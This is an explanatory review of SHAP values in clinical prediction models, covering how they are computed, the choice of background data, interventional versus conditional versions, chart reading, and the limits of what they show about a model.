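# SHAP values and bootstrap resampling in clinical machine learning: what they show about a model and what they do not

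## Clinical classifiers and the claim that they have been made transparent

A clinical classifier is a model that turns a patient's measurements into a predicted risk or a yes/no label. Doctors have used simple ones for decades, such as the Framingham score for the risk of cardiovascular disease and FRAX for the risk of an osteoporotic fracture. Machine learning has made new ones much easier to build, and researchers now publish thousands of prediction models a year, according to the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the reporting guideline for such studies.

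Many newer clinical models are too complicated to understand by reading them, which is a problem when a doctor has to act on their predictions. Researchers often use SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to address this by dividing a single prediction among the measurements that went into it. Papers that use SHAP often describe the model as transparent, and many add resampling, which repeats a calculation on random redraws of the same patients, as a further check. Whether that description is fair depends on what the model, SHAP and resampling each do.

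### From measurements to a risk

A hypothetical 58-year-old man sees a cardiologist about chest pain. The clinic records his age, sex, cholesterol and fasting blood sugar, and puts him on a treadmill. His heart rate peaks at 122 beats per minute, the exercise brings on his pain, and his electrocardiogram shows ST depression, a dip in the trace which suggests that the heart muscle is short of blood. Each of these inputs is a feature. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a public heart disease dataset for teaching, with eleven features of this kind for 1,189 patients from five hospital systems. A classifier takes the man's values and returns a number, say 0.72, meaning a 72% risk that he has coronary artery disease. If the clinic counts anything above 0.5 as positive, his label is "yes".

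Developers build the classifier from a training set of patients whose diagnoses they already know. An algorithm searches for rules that give high risks to the patients with the disease and low risks to the rest. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training patients and then do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. Developers therefore measure accuracy only on a test set of other patients, held back from training. Collins and colleagues specify that no participant should appear in both sets.

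These papers very often use tree ensembles. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of splits (maximum heart rate below 130 or not, then ST depression above 1 mm or not) until each patient lands in a small group. The predicted risk is the share of training patients in that group who had the disease. One tree is easy to read but usually not very accurate, so an ensemble combines hundreds. A random forest averages trees grown on different random samples of the patients. Gradient boosting grows trees one after another and fits each new tree to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting program, adds up the outputs of its trees to get a score F and converts the score into a risk with p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−F</sup>). Caterson, Lewin and Williamson (2024) reviewed 76 studies in *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record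 research* and found that researchers had tried XGBoost in 51 of them.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Suppose the test set has 200 patients, 80 with the disease and 120 without. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 68 of the 80, a sensitivity of 85%, and clears 96 of the 120, a specificity of 80%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 might catch 75 of the 80 but clear only 78 of the 120. Choosing a threshold therefore means trading missed cases against false alarms.

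AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. The 200 test patients make 80 × 120 = 9,600 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.88 means that the classifier ranks 8,448 of them correctly. Random ranking would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. *Transparency of reporting and methodological conduct*, a review of models for shoulder replacement, uses a common scale on which 0.70 to 0.79 is fair and 0.80 to 0.89 is good.

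AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. If a software fault halved every predicted risk, our patient's 72% would become 36% and the AUROC would not change. But the fault would destroy the model's calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 30 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% turn out to have the disease. Calibration matters most when doctors tell a patient the predicted risk. *Seminal-Plasma Molecular Biomarkers as a Liquid Biopsy of Testicular Function*, a review about predicting whether surgeons will find sperm in infertile men, warns that a badly calibrated model with an impressive AUROC can predict a 30% chance when the true chance is 5%.

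All of these figures can come from a test set drawn from the same hospital as the training set. External validation is more demanding because it tests a finished model on patients from another place or time. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a review of heart damage from cancer drugs, uses the term slightly more narrowly, for tests at other institutions, and calls a test on later patients from the same institution temporal validation. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, call external validation important but often neglected.

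Clinical models can perform much worse on patients from outside databases. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care. One XGBoost model, for patients whose sepsis had led to acute respiratory failure, had an AUROC of 0.812 on its training patients and 0.714 on an outside database. Some of that fall is ordinary overfitting, which inflates performance on training data. Another model, for sepsis with liver injury, scored 0.856 in internal validation, 0.880 on one outside database and 0.697 on a second, so good performance on one outside database does not guarantee good performance on another.

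### Black boxes and post-hoc explanations

People call a model a black box when they cannot tell how it gets from features to risk. Anyone with the file for a tree ensemble can print every split, but the model is still hard to follow because there may be many thousands of splits and a patient's risk depends on the sum of all the trees.

Logistic regression, the traditional tool of medical statistics, computes the log-odds of disease, log(p/(1 − p)), as a weighted sum of the features. If the weight for age is 0.05 per year, then ten more years add 0.5 to the log-odds and multiply the odds of disease by about 1.65, whatever the patient's other values are. The weights define the model, so a reader who has them needs no further explanation of it. A short decision tree or a points score can also be read directly.

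A post-hoc explanation describes a model's behaviour and is computed by a separate method after training. SHAP is the leading example. Suppose the classifier's average prediction is 45%, so the man's 72% is 27 percentage points above it. SHAP might assign +14 points to his ST depression, +9 to his low maximum heart rate, +7 to the pain on exercise and −3 to everything else, which adds up to 27. Each share is a SHAP value. The doctor gets a short summary of one prediction, but the ensemble stays as complicated as before, and the summary does not show whether the prediction is correct.

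Padmanabhan and colleagues recall a case that Rich Caruana and others published in 2015, in which a risk model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to suffer complications. The lower risk came from the more aggressive treatment doctors had given those patients, not from asthma itself. A hospital that used such a model to decide who needed care could have sent home patients who needed it.

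Researchers disagree about what to do. In *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) accept post-hoc explanations if developers test their stability, report them openly and validate them clinically. They also want a directly readable model kept as a benchmark wherever it predicts about as well. Caterson and colleagues are less favourable to models that are readable by design, and say their predictions are generally regarded as inferior. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) argues that trust should come from rigorous validation and from studies of how a model affects decisions, and that explanations cannot be expected to supply it.

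### The usual paper

Papers that present an "explainable" classifier tend to follow the same plan. The researchers take a cohort from their own hospital or download a public dataset, train several algorithms on it, and apply SHAP to the one that performs best. A bar chart then ranks the features by mean absolute SHAP, the average magnitude of each feature's SHAP values across patients. Often the paper also includes a second chart for one or two individual patients and describes a round of resampling in its methods.

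Zhang and colleagues use a study of this type as their running example. In that study, researchers trained eight algorithms to predict *E. coli* infection in 52,554 intensive care patients and chose a support vector machine (a classifier that separates the two groups with a boundary) with an AUROC of 0.745. They then used SHAP and named gender, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium as the leading predictors.

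Clinical papers differ in how much they claim for SHAP. *Developing an explainable machine learning model using body composition*, a study of dialysis patients, describes SHAP as a method that reduces the black box nature of machine learning and "improves transparency". *Predicting in-hospital mortality in ICU patients with lymphoma using machine learning models* makes a stronger claim, that its SHAP analysis "validated the key variables" chosen in an earlier selection step. *Development and validation of a nomogram for predicting ADL outcomes*, a study of recovery after stroke, combines SHAP with the bootstrap, which draws patients at random with replacement to make new datasets of the same size. The study used 1,000 resamples to assess overfitting and the model's stability, and separately ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. Readers who see both methods in one section can easily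 mistake the bootstrap for a check on the SHAP ranking.

Many of these papers use data from a few hundred patients, though the share that do varies by field. In kidney disease, Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, found that 60 of 169 studies used the same public dataset of 400 cases. In surgery, by contrast, Dong, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction*, report a median cohort of 5,757 patients across 190 studies, only 31 of which had fewer than 500.

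### How common SHAP is, and how seldom anyone checks it

In a review of health-record studies by Caterson and colleagues, 63 out of 76 studies used SHAP. The review included only studies that already used a post-hoc explanation method suitable for any type of model, so the figure shows that researchers who explain a model in this way mostly choose SHAP, not that most medical models come with an explanation.

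Reviews that included studies whether or not they explained their models found very different rates of explanation. Dong and colleagues found an explanation method in 56 of their 190 surgical studies, and SHAP in 26. In kidney disease, 16 of 169 studies used an explanation method, and seven used SHAP. In sepsis, 64 of 75 did, and SHAP was again the most common method. Part of the difference probably comes from the kind of work each field produces. Many kidney studies compare algorithms on one benchmark, while 44 of the 75 sepsis studies settled on boosting models, which Mazza and colleagues note are well suited to SHAP. Dates also matter, since the surgical review stopped at June 2023 and the sepsis review ran to April 2026.

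Studies report explanations much more often than they check them. Only one paper in the health-record review that used SHAP or LIME (a rival method that fits a simple linear model around one patient) reported its settings for the method. Suleiman and colleagues found no kidney study in which clinicians had comprehensively validated the explanations. In sepsis studies, the typical explanation was a ranking of features over the whole cohort, and few studies connected it to a treatment decision or to anything a clinician did.

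The fullest count is a cardiology review by Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2024), *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology*, which covered 213 studies that had explained a model that used images, heart tracings or patient records. In 43% of them, nobody evaluated the explanation. In another 37%, researchers compared it with earlier publications. Researchers asked clinicians or other experts in only 23 studies, mostly without reporting how many they asked or how experienced they were, and used a quantitative test in 27. Across all these evaluations, only one study's explanation contradicted earlier findings. The explanations may nearly all have been sound, but a test that almost every explanation passes is weak evidence of that, and Salih and colleagues point out that researchers who search the literature for support may pick the papers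 that agree with them.

The models themselves often lack basic checks as well. Of the 169 kidney studies, 12 reported calibration figures and 21 reported external validation. Of the 75 sepsis studies, 38 reported calibration figures and 27 reported external validation. There are exceptions. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* ran SHAP on patients from outside hospitals as well as its own, to see whether the model relied on the same features there.

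### Five claims in one word

Padmanabhan and colleagues define "transparency" fairly strictly, to include a model's structure, its training data, the population it covers and its performance. Most papers use the word more loosely, and a reader could take it to mean any of five claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. The explanation describes the model. If SHAP assigns 14 of the man's 27 points to ST depression, then that is a correct account of how this classifier used his ST depression. The name for this property is fidelity.

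2. The explanation is repeatable. Had the researchers enrolled different patients from the same clinic, ST depression would still have come out on top. Stability, as the property is known, also covers changes in the random seed (the number that fixes the chance steps in training) and in the background data, the reference patients against whom a SHAP value compares the man.

3. The explanation describes the disease. On this reading his low maximum heart rate reveals something about his arteries, and not, for instance, about a drug he takes that slows the heart. Plausibility is a different matter, because it means agreement with what clinicians already believe, and clinicians can be wrong.

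4. The explanation helps clinicians. A cardiologist who sees the 72% together with its SHAP values makes better decisions than one who sees the 72% alone. Testing this takes experiments with people, and Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, found 31 studies that had evaluated explanations with their human users.

5. Someone has checked the model and its explanation well enough for use. The check has to concern a stated purpose, in the kind of clinic where doctors will rely on the output, and it has to be one that the explanation could have failed.

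## How a SHAP value is calculated

SHAP uses a method from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a payoff among people who earned it together. Suppose two people each own a right-hand glove, a third person owns a left-hand glove, and a pair sells for £1. None of them can earn anything alone. Shapley's method is to imagine the three arriving one at a time, credit each with whatever their arrival adds to the total, and average over every possible order. The owner of the left-hand glove adds £1 in the four of the six orders where he doesn't arrive first, so he gets about 67p. The other two get about 17p each.

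Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, write the share of player j as

φ<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of players, and S is a group of players that does not include j. The sum runs over all such groups, including the empty one. |S| is the number of players in the group, and v(S) is the payoff the group can earn by itself. The second bracket is what j adds by joining S. The first bracket is the fraction of all M! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before j. With three players, this fraction is 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each of the other two alone, and 1/3 for joining both.

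Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole payoff. Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who add the same amount to every group. The null player axiom requires a share of zero for a player who adds nothing to any group. Additivity requires a player's share of the combined payoff from two games to equal the sum of their shares in each. Somebody must specify v for every group before the axioms can determine the shares, and most disagreements about SHAP are about what v should be.

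### From players to features

According to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied Shapley's rule to individual predictions in 2010 and 2014, treating the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the method SHAP and showed that six existing explanation methods all express a prediction as a sum of feature contributions. They also proved that only Shapley values combine this form with local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is another name for efficiency. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no credit. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every group as before, the feature's SHAP value cannot fall.

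A hypothetical classifier uses two yes/no features, angina (chest pain) on exercise and a low maximum heart rate. The 58-year-old man from the cardiology clinic has both. His predicted risk is 0.30 with neither feature known, 0.50 with only his angina known, 0.40 with only his low maximum heart rate known, and 0.80 with both known.

If angina comes first, it raises the risk from 0.30 to 0.50, a contribution of 0.20. If it comes second, it raises the risk from 0.40 to 0.80, a contribution of 0.40. The average, 0.30, is the SHAP value of angina. Low heart rate adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.20. The two values sum to 0.50, which is the difference between 0.80 and 0.30.

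Each feature contributes more when the other is already present because the classifier predicts extra risk for the combination. Separately, the features add 0.20 and 0.10 to the prediction, but together they add 0.50. The extra 0.20 comes from the combination, and SHAP gives half of it to each feature. An equal split matches intuition in simple cases. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes an experiment in which 34 online participants learned that having both a fever and a cough raised a person's risk from 20 to 80. The most common response was to credit each symptom with 30 points.

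But after the split, anyone who reads only the two totals cannot see the effect of the combination. The textbook chapter gives a more difficult example, a random forest that predicts who survived the *Titanic*. For an eight-year-old boy in first class, the contributions of his fare and his class changed sign depending on the order in which they entered the calculation. The chapter advises caution with the SHAP values of two features that interact so strongly. Lundberg and colleagues also defined SHAP interaction values, which report the joint part separately but produce a table of numbers for each patient.

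### Background data

The example took the risk "with only angina known" as given, but most classifiers cannot produce this number directly because they need a value for every feature. SHAP calculates it with the trained classifier by filling in the unknown features from the background data. It gives every reference patient the man's values for the known features, leaves their other values unchanged, runs the classifier on each of them and averages the predictions. Training a separate model for each group of features would require 2,048 models for eleven features, and the result would no longer explain the model that the clinic uses.

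These 100 background patients produce the numbers in the example:

| Angina | Low heart rate | Background patients | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10 | 0.80 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 0.20 |
| No | Yes | 40 | 0.30 |
| No | No | 40 | 0.20 |

The average prediction over all 100 is 0.30. If we set angina to "yes" for everyone, the 50 with a low heart rate get 0.80 and the other 50 get 0.20, which averages 0.50. If we set low heart rate to "yes" for everyone instead, 20 get 0.80 and 80 get 0.30, which averages 0.40.

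Now suppose the background patients come from a specialist clinic where 60 of 100 have angina, and low heart rate occurs in half of the patients with angina and half of those without. The four averages become 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80. The SHAP value of angina falls to 0.15 and that of low heart rate rises to 0.25, so the ranking reverses. The man and the classifier are the same, but angina is common in the new reference group, so it explains less of why his risk is above the group's average.

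Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, make the same point with a model that recommends applicants to a removals company only if they are both male and good at lifting. The rule treats the two features identically, but their SHAP values depend on the background data. If 90% of people in the background are men and half are good lifters, an applicant who is both has SHAP values of 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting. If every combination is equally common, both values are 0.375. Merrick and Taly conclude that a SHAP value is a comparison with a reference group, which the analyst should choose to suit the question. For example, a cardiologist who asks why a man's risk is higher than that of other men his age needs a background of those men, not the whole training set. Using a small random sample of background patients also adds some chance variation to the values.

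### Two ways to fill the gap

In the example, angina and heart rate were unrelated in the background data. Clinical features are usually correlated, and then there are two ways to fill in the missing values. Interventional SHAP takes them from the background patients regardless of the values already known. Conditional SHAP accounts for the correlations. If the known feature is a high creatinine, a marker of poor kidney function, it fills in the other features with values typical of patients with a high creatinine. Some papers call interventional SHAP "marginal" and conditional SHAP "observational".

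*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with a model that outputs the value of feature 1 and ignores feature 2, which is an exact copy of feature 1. This could happen if a hospital database stored one test result under two names. Both features are 0 in half the patients and 1 in the other half, and the patient whose prediction is being explained has a 1 for both.

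| | Neither known | Only 1 known | Only 2 known | Both known | SHAP value of 1 | SHAP value of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Interventional and conditional SHAP differ only when feature 2 alone is known. Interventional SHAP fills in feature 1 from all the background patients, half of whom have a 0. Conditional SHAP fills in a 1, because a patient with a 1 for feature 2 must also have a 1 for feature 1. Conditional SHAP therefore gives half the credit to feature 2, which the model does not use.

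### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined SHAP values with conditional averages, which are hard to estimate, and then approximated them by assuming that the features are independent, which gives the interventional version. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the definition or the approximation is right.

Janzing and colleagues defend the approximation. They treat the model as a device whose inputs cause its output. To find out what one input does, an experimenter would set it to a value and leave the others as they usually are, and interventional SHAP does the same. They object that a conditional SHAP value can be far from zero for a feature the model ignores. Shapley's null-player axiom does not prevent this, because it applies to v, and under the conditional definition v changes when feature 2 becomes known.

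Aas and colleagues favour the conditional version because, when features are correlated, the interventional version can combine values that never occur together. Haemoglobin and haematocrit, for example, are blood measurements that rise and fall together, but interventional SHAP can pair a severely anaemic patient's haemoglobin with another patient's normal haematocrit. The training data contained no such patients, so the model's output for them may be meaningless, but it still goes into the average. Aas and colleagues developed ways to estimate the conditional version and showed that the choice can matter in practice. In a model of mortgage default, their method ranked one group of features as the strongest reason for a customer's high risk, while the standard method ranked the same group as the strongest factor lowering that risk.

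Both papers include numerical tests, but these cannot settle the argument. In a ten-feature simulation by Aas and colleagues, the average error was 1.182 for the standard method and 0.199 for their best one. They measured error against the conditional values, so the test shows how well each method estimates those values, not whether they are the right values to use. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and defined a feature's correct share as its weight times the patient's distance from the average, β(x − mean). That is the interventional SHAP value of a linear model, so the interventional version was bound to do well.

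Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose. Their first example is a bank's linear model of loan default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value, set them to their averages one after another, and recorded how fast the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This is nearly guaranteed for a linear model, but the interventional values still show a rejected applicant which features the bank's model responded to.

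Their second example is about discovering which genes affect a drug response. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional SHAP, because the conditional version gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped in favour of a correlated gene. But interventional SHAP also did better when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for conditional SHAP took six hours.

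Conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature that was never an input. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit because it correlates with the model's inputs. This could help an auditor who suspects that a model is reconstructing a sensitive feature, such as ethnicity, from its correlates, but it would mislead a doctor who read the explanation as a list of what the model uses.

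The interventional version is the more natural choice for a paper that claims to show how its classifier reached a prediction, though the unrealistic patients remain a problem. Its name is unfortunate because the intervention is on the model's inputs, not on the patient. SHAP values cannot show whether changing a feature would change the patient's outcome, as Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *FADO*. Authors should at least report which version they used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy and reporting checklist, states that the choice of v is often the most consequential one in this kind of explanation.

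### Sampling and TreeSHAP

The exact formula quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Thirty features form more than a billion groups, and each group needs its own average over the background data. Štrumbelj and Kononenko drew some orders at random and averaged the contributions over those. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead samples groups of features, computes v for each, and fits a weighted linear regression. With the right weights, which are largest for very small and very large groups, the coefficients are estimates of the SHAP values. Both methods work for any type of model, but they are approximate, and a second run with a different random seed gives slightly different values.

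Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Explainable AI for Trees* that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time to produce low-noise explanations for a kidney disease model with 333 features and 10,745 clinic visits.

TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees. A tree has a limited number of leaves, the end points where it assigns a prediction, and many groups of features lead to the same leaf. The algorithm goes down each tree once and tracks the proportion of groups of each size that reach each leaf. Additivity then lets it add up the results from all the trees. The computing time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every extra feature. Lundberg, Erion and Lee's 2018 paper reports explaining one prediction from an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees and 100 features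 in 0.08 seconds.

TreeSHAP is exact for a given definition of v, meaning it has no sampling error, but its two versions define v differently. One version needs no separate background data. It follows the patient's branch when a split uses a known feature, and follows both branches when the feature is unknown, weighting each by the number of training patients who went that way. Suppose our two-feature classifier is a tree that splits first on angina, and its training patients are the 100 in the first table. If only the man's low heart rate is known, the algorithm gives a weight of 20/100 to the angina branch, where his risk is 0.80, and 80/100 to the other branch, where it is 0.30. The result is 0.40, as before.

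With correlated features, this version of TreeSHAP only roughly approximates conditional SHAP. In the ten-feature simulation by Aas and colleagues, its error was 1.181, almost the same as the standard method's 1.182. The other version computes interventional values from a set of background patients. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 such patients in their 2019 experiments. The first version was the default when they wrote, but Janzing and colleagues noted later that year that the software had changed. If a paper says only that it "used TreeSHAP", readers therefore can't tell which definition its chart uses.

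### Log-odds and probabilities

The SHAP values in the angina example are differences in probability. For an XGBoost model, TreeSHAP values are normally in log-odds instead, because TreeSHAP works on the summed score of the trees, which is in log-odds.

If we repeat the angina calculation in log-odds, with the first set of background patients, the SHAP values are 1.34 for angina and 0.94 for low heart rate. The starting point is −0.89, which corresponds to a risk of 29% rather than 30% because averaging log-odds gives a different result from averaging probabilities. The value of 1.34 is a change in log-odds, not in probability. It multiplies the odds by about 3.8, which would raise a risk of 10% to 30%, but a risk of 90% only to 97%.

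There is no exact way to convert SHAP values between the log-odds and probability scales. Analysts who want SHAP values in probability have to calculate them on that scale from the start, which the background-data version of TreeSHAP allows. Aas and colleagues point out that adding up some of the contributions in probability can give a total below 0 or above 1, while contributions in log-odds are hard for people to interpret. They regard the choice of scale as more practical than mathematical.

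### Reading the charts

The beeswarm plot, or summary plot, is the most detailed of the common SHAP charts. Each row is a feature and each dot is one patient. A dot's horizontal position is that patient's SHAP value for the feature, so a dot to the right of zero means the feature raised that patient's predicted risk. The dot's colour shows the patient's value for the feature, usually from blue for low to red for high. Dots pile up where many patients have similar SHAP values.

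If the row for maximum heart rate has blue dots on the right and red dots on the left, the classifier assigns higher risks to patients with low heart rates. If the colours are mixed, the feature's effect probably depends on other features. Lundberg, Erion and Lee drew a beeswarm plot for a model that predicted deaths over 20 years among 9,932 Americans. Age was the top feature, and its dots changed colour smoothly from left to right. Systolic blood pressure made a large difference only for the minority with high readings, whose dots formed a long tail to the right.

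The simpler bar chart of mean absolute SHAP cannot distinguish a common small effect from a rare large one. Suppose one feature has SHAP values of +0.05 in half the patients and −0.05 in the rest, while another has +0.25 in one patient out of ten and about −0.03 in the others. Both have a mean absolute SHAP of about 0.05 and get bars of nearly the same length, although the second feature affects the prediction far more for one patient in ten. The chart also doesn't show the direction of an effect, so a long bar for cholesterol does not mean that high cholesterol raised the predicted risk.

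Many papers also report gain, the tree model's own importance score. Gain measures how much the splits on a feature improved the fit to the training patients, so it depends on their actual outcomes. Mean absolute SHAP measures how far a feature moves the predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct. The two can rank features differently. Lundberg, Erion and Lee compare two small models that predict risk from fever and cough, with equal numbers of patients in each combination of symptoms. Model A predicts 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Model B makes the same predictions but adds 10 for anyone with a cough.

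| | Fever: gain | Cough: gain | Fever: mean absolute SHAP | Cough: mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 33% | 67% | 20 | 20 |
| Model B | 56% | 44% | 20 | 25 |

In model A the two symptoms play identical roles, but cough has a much higher gain than fever because the tree splits on fever first and most of the improvement in fit comes at the second split, on cough. Cough matters more in model B, so the tree splits on it first, and its gain falls below fever's. Mean absolute SHAP is equal for the two symptoms in model A and higher for cough in model B, because it averages over both orders.

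## Does a SHAP value describe the model?

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. A SHAP value can fall short of it because the software miscalculates the value or because the value measures something other than what the reader wants to know.

Researchers can check SHAP software against exact Shapley values when a model is small enough to compute them. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the two for 3,200 predictions by simple classifiers with six to ten yes/no features. The software ranked all the features correctly in only 113 cases (3.5%). In 70% of cases it misordered at most eight pairs of features (ten features make 45 pairs). Part of the discrepancy may come from the sample of inputs the software used as background data, and features with almost equal Shapley values can easily swap places.

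TreeSHAP has no sampling error, so clinical papers that use it mostly avoid this problem. Most of the dispute is about whether readers can learn what they want to know from even an exact SHAP value.

### What if the feature changed?

A doctor looking at a SHAP value usually wants to know how the prediction would change if the feature changed. Suppose a classifier uses only potassium, which is dangerous for the heart when too low or too high. The predicted risk is 0.30 for low potassium, 0.10 for normal and 0.50 for high. A third of the background patients fall into each group, so the average prediction is 0.30.

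With only one feature, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average. A patient with low potassium therefore has a SHAP value of 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, and her doctor could easily conclude that potassium doesn't matter to her prediction. But if her potassium were normal, the classifier would predict 0.10, a third of her present risk. (Whether treatment would lower her actual risk is a separate matter.)

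The zero is not a mistake. SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the average, and hers doesn't differ.

A chart of the whole cohort would show that the model uses potassium, since the SHAP values are −0.20 for normal and +0.20 for high potassium and the mean absolute SHAP is 0.13, but it would not show a direction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove that a feature can rank above another in mean absolute SHAP and still have no overall direction, for example if low and high values raise the prediction equally. They suggest publishing a straight-line summary of the model's predictions next to the SHAP ranking, with a fidelity score that measures how much of the variation in the predictions the summary reproduces. The best straight line through the potassium model's predictions rises from 0.20 to 0.40 but has a fidelity of only 0.25, so "risk rises with potassium" would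 describe the model poorly.

### Why this prediction and not the average one

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the opposite example, in which the SHAP value is large but changing the feature cannot help. The model gives people a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average score is 0 and someone with x = 1 scores 2, so the SHAP value of x for her is +2. Any change in x would lower her score, because 2 is the maximum, although she might think that a higher x would raise it.

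Another example in the same paper is a model that multiplies independent features, each with a mean of zero. SHAP gives every feature an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. With two features whose values are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. But adding 0.1 to the first feature raises the output to 1.01, while adding 0.1 to the second raises it to 2.

Kumar and colleagues connect this to additivity, one of Shapley's axioms. Additivity suits models that are sums, such as linear models, whose SHAP values match the usual interpretation of a coefficient. They find no equally natural interpretation of SHAP values for models that multiply features together.

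They also show that storing one feature twice can change the SHAP values of the others, at least in conditional SHAP. In the earlier example, angina had a SHAP value of 0.30 and low heart rate had 0.20. If the dataset contained heart rate under two names, conditional SHAP would give 0.33 to angina and 0.08 to each copy of heart rate, although every prediction would stay the same. With interventional SHAP, a developer can exploit the unrealistic patients it creates to hide a model's use of a sensitive feature.

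SHAP values are nevertheless exact answers to a definite question, which Kumar and colleagues themselves put as "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average prediction. An analyst can bring that question closer to the doctor's by choosing different background data, as Merrick and Taly recommend. If all the background patients have normal potassium, the SHAP value of low potassium becomes 0.30 − 0.10 = +0.20, which is how much the predicted risk would fall if the patient's potassium were normal.

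This solution stops working when features interact. The man in the angina example has a predicted risk of 0.80. Suppose the background contains only patients with neither angina nor a low heart rate, whose risk is 0.20. Angina alone leaves the risk at 0.20, and a low heart rate alone raises it to 0.30. The SHAP value of angina is then the average of 0 and 0.50, or 0.25. But if the man had no angina, his predicted risk would fall from 0.80 to 0.30, a drop of twice the SHAP value. The SHAP value is smaller because it averages this drop with the effect of angina in someone with a normal heart rate, even though the man's heart rate is low.

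### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a SHAP value need not give even a hint of what would happen if the feature changed. Four versions of the potassium classifier illustrate this. All four predict 0.30 for the patient with low potassium.

| Version | Risk at normal potassium | Risk at high potassium | SHAP value of her low potassium | Change in her risk if potassium were normal |
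|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | +0.20 |

Versions A, B and C make the same predictions as each other for low and normal potassium. Their SHAP values differ only because they make different predictions for people with high potassium, who have little to do with her. Versions A and D give her the same SHAP value, but normal potassium would lower her predicted risk in one and raise it in the other.

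The theorems cover any method that is both complete and linear. Completeness is another name for Shapley's efficiency axiom. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues also assume that the background data include some values outside the range the reader is asking about, and that the model belongs to a family flexible enough to allow any shape inside that range, joined to straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

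These premises imply that for any behaviour near the patient and any SHAP value, some model has both. Suppose a reader uses the SHAP value to judge whether the prediction rises or falls as the feature increases. On the least favourable model of each kind, the sensitivity and specificity of this test add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

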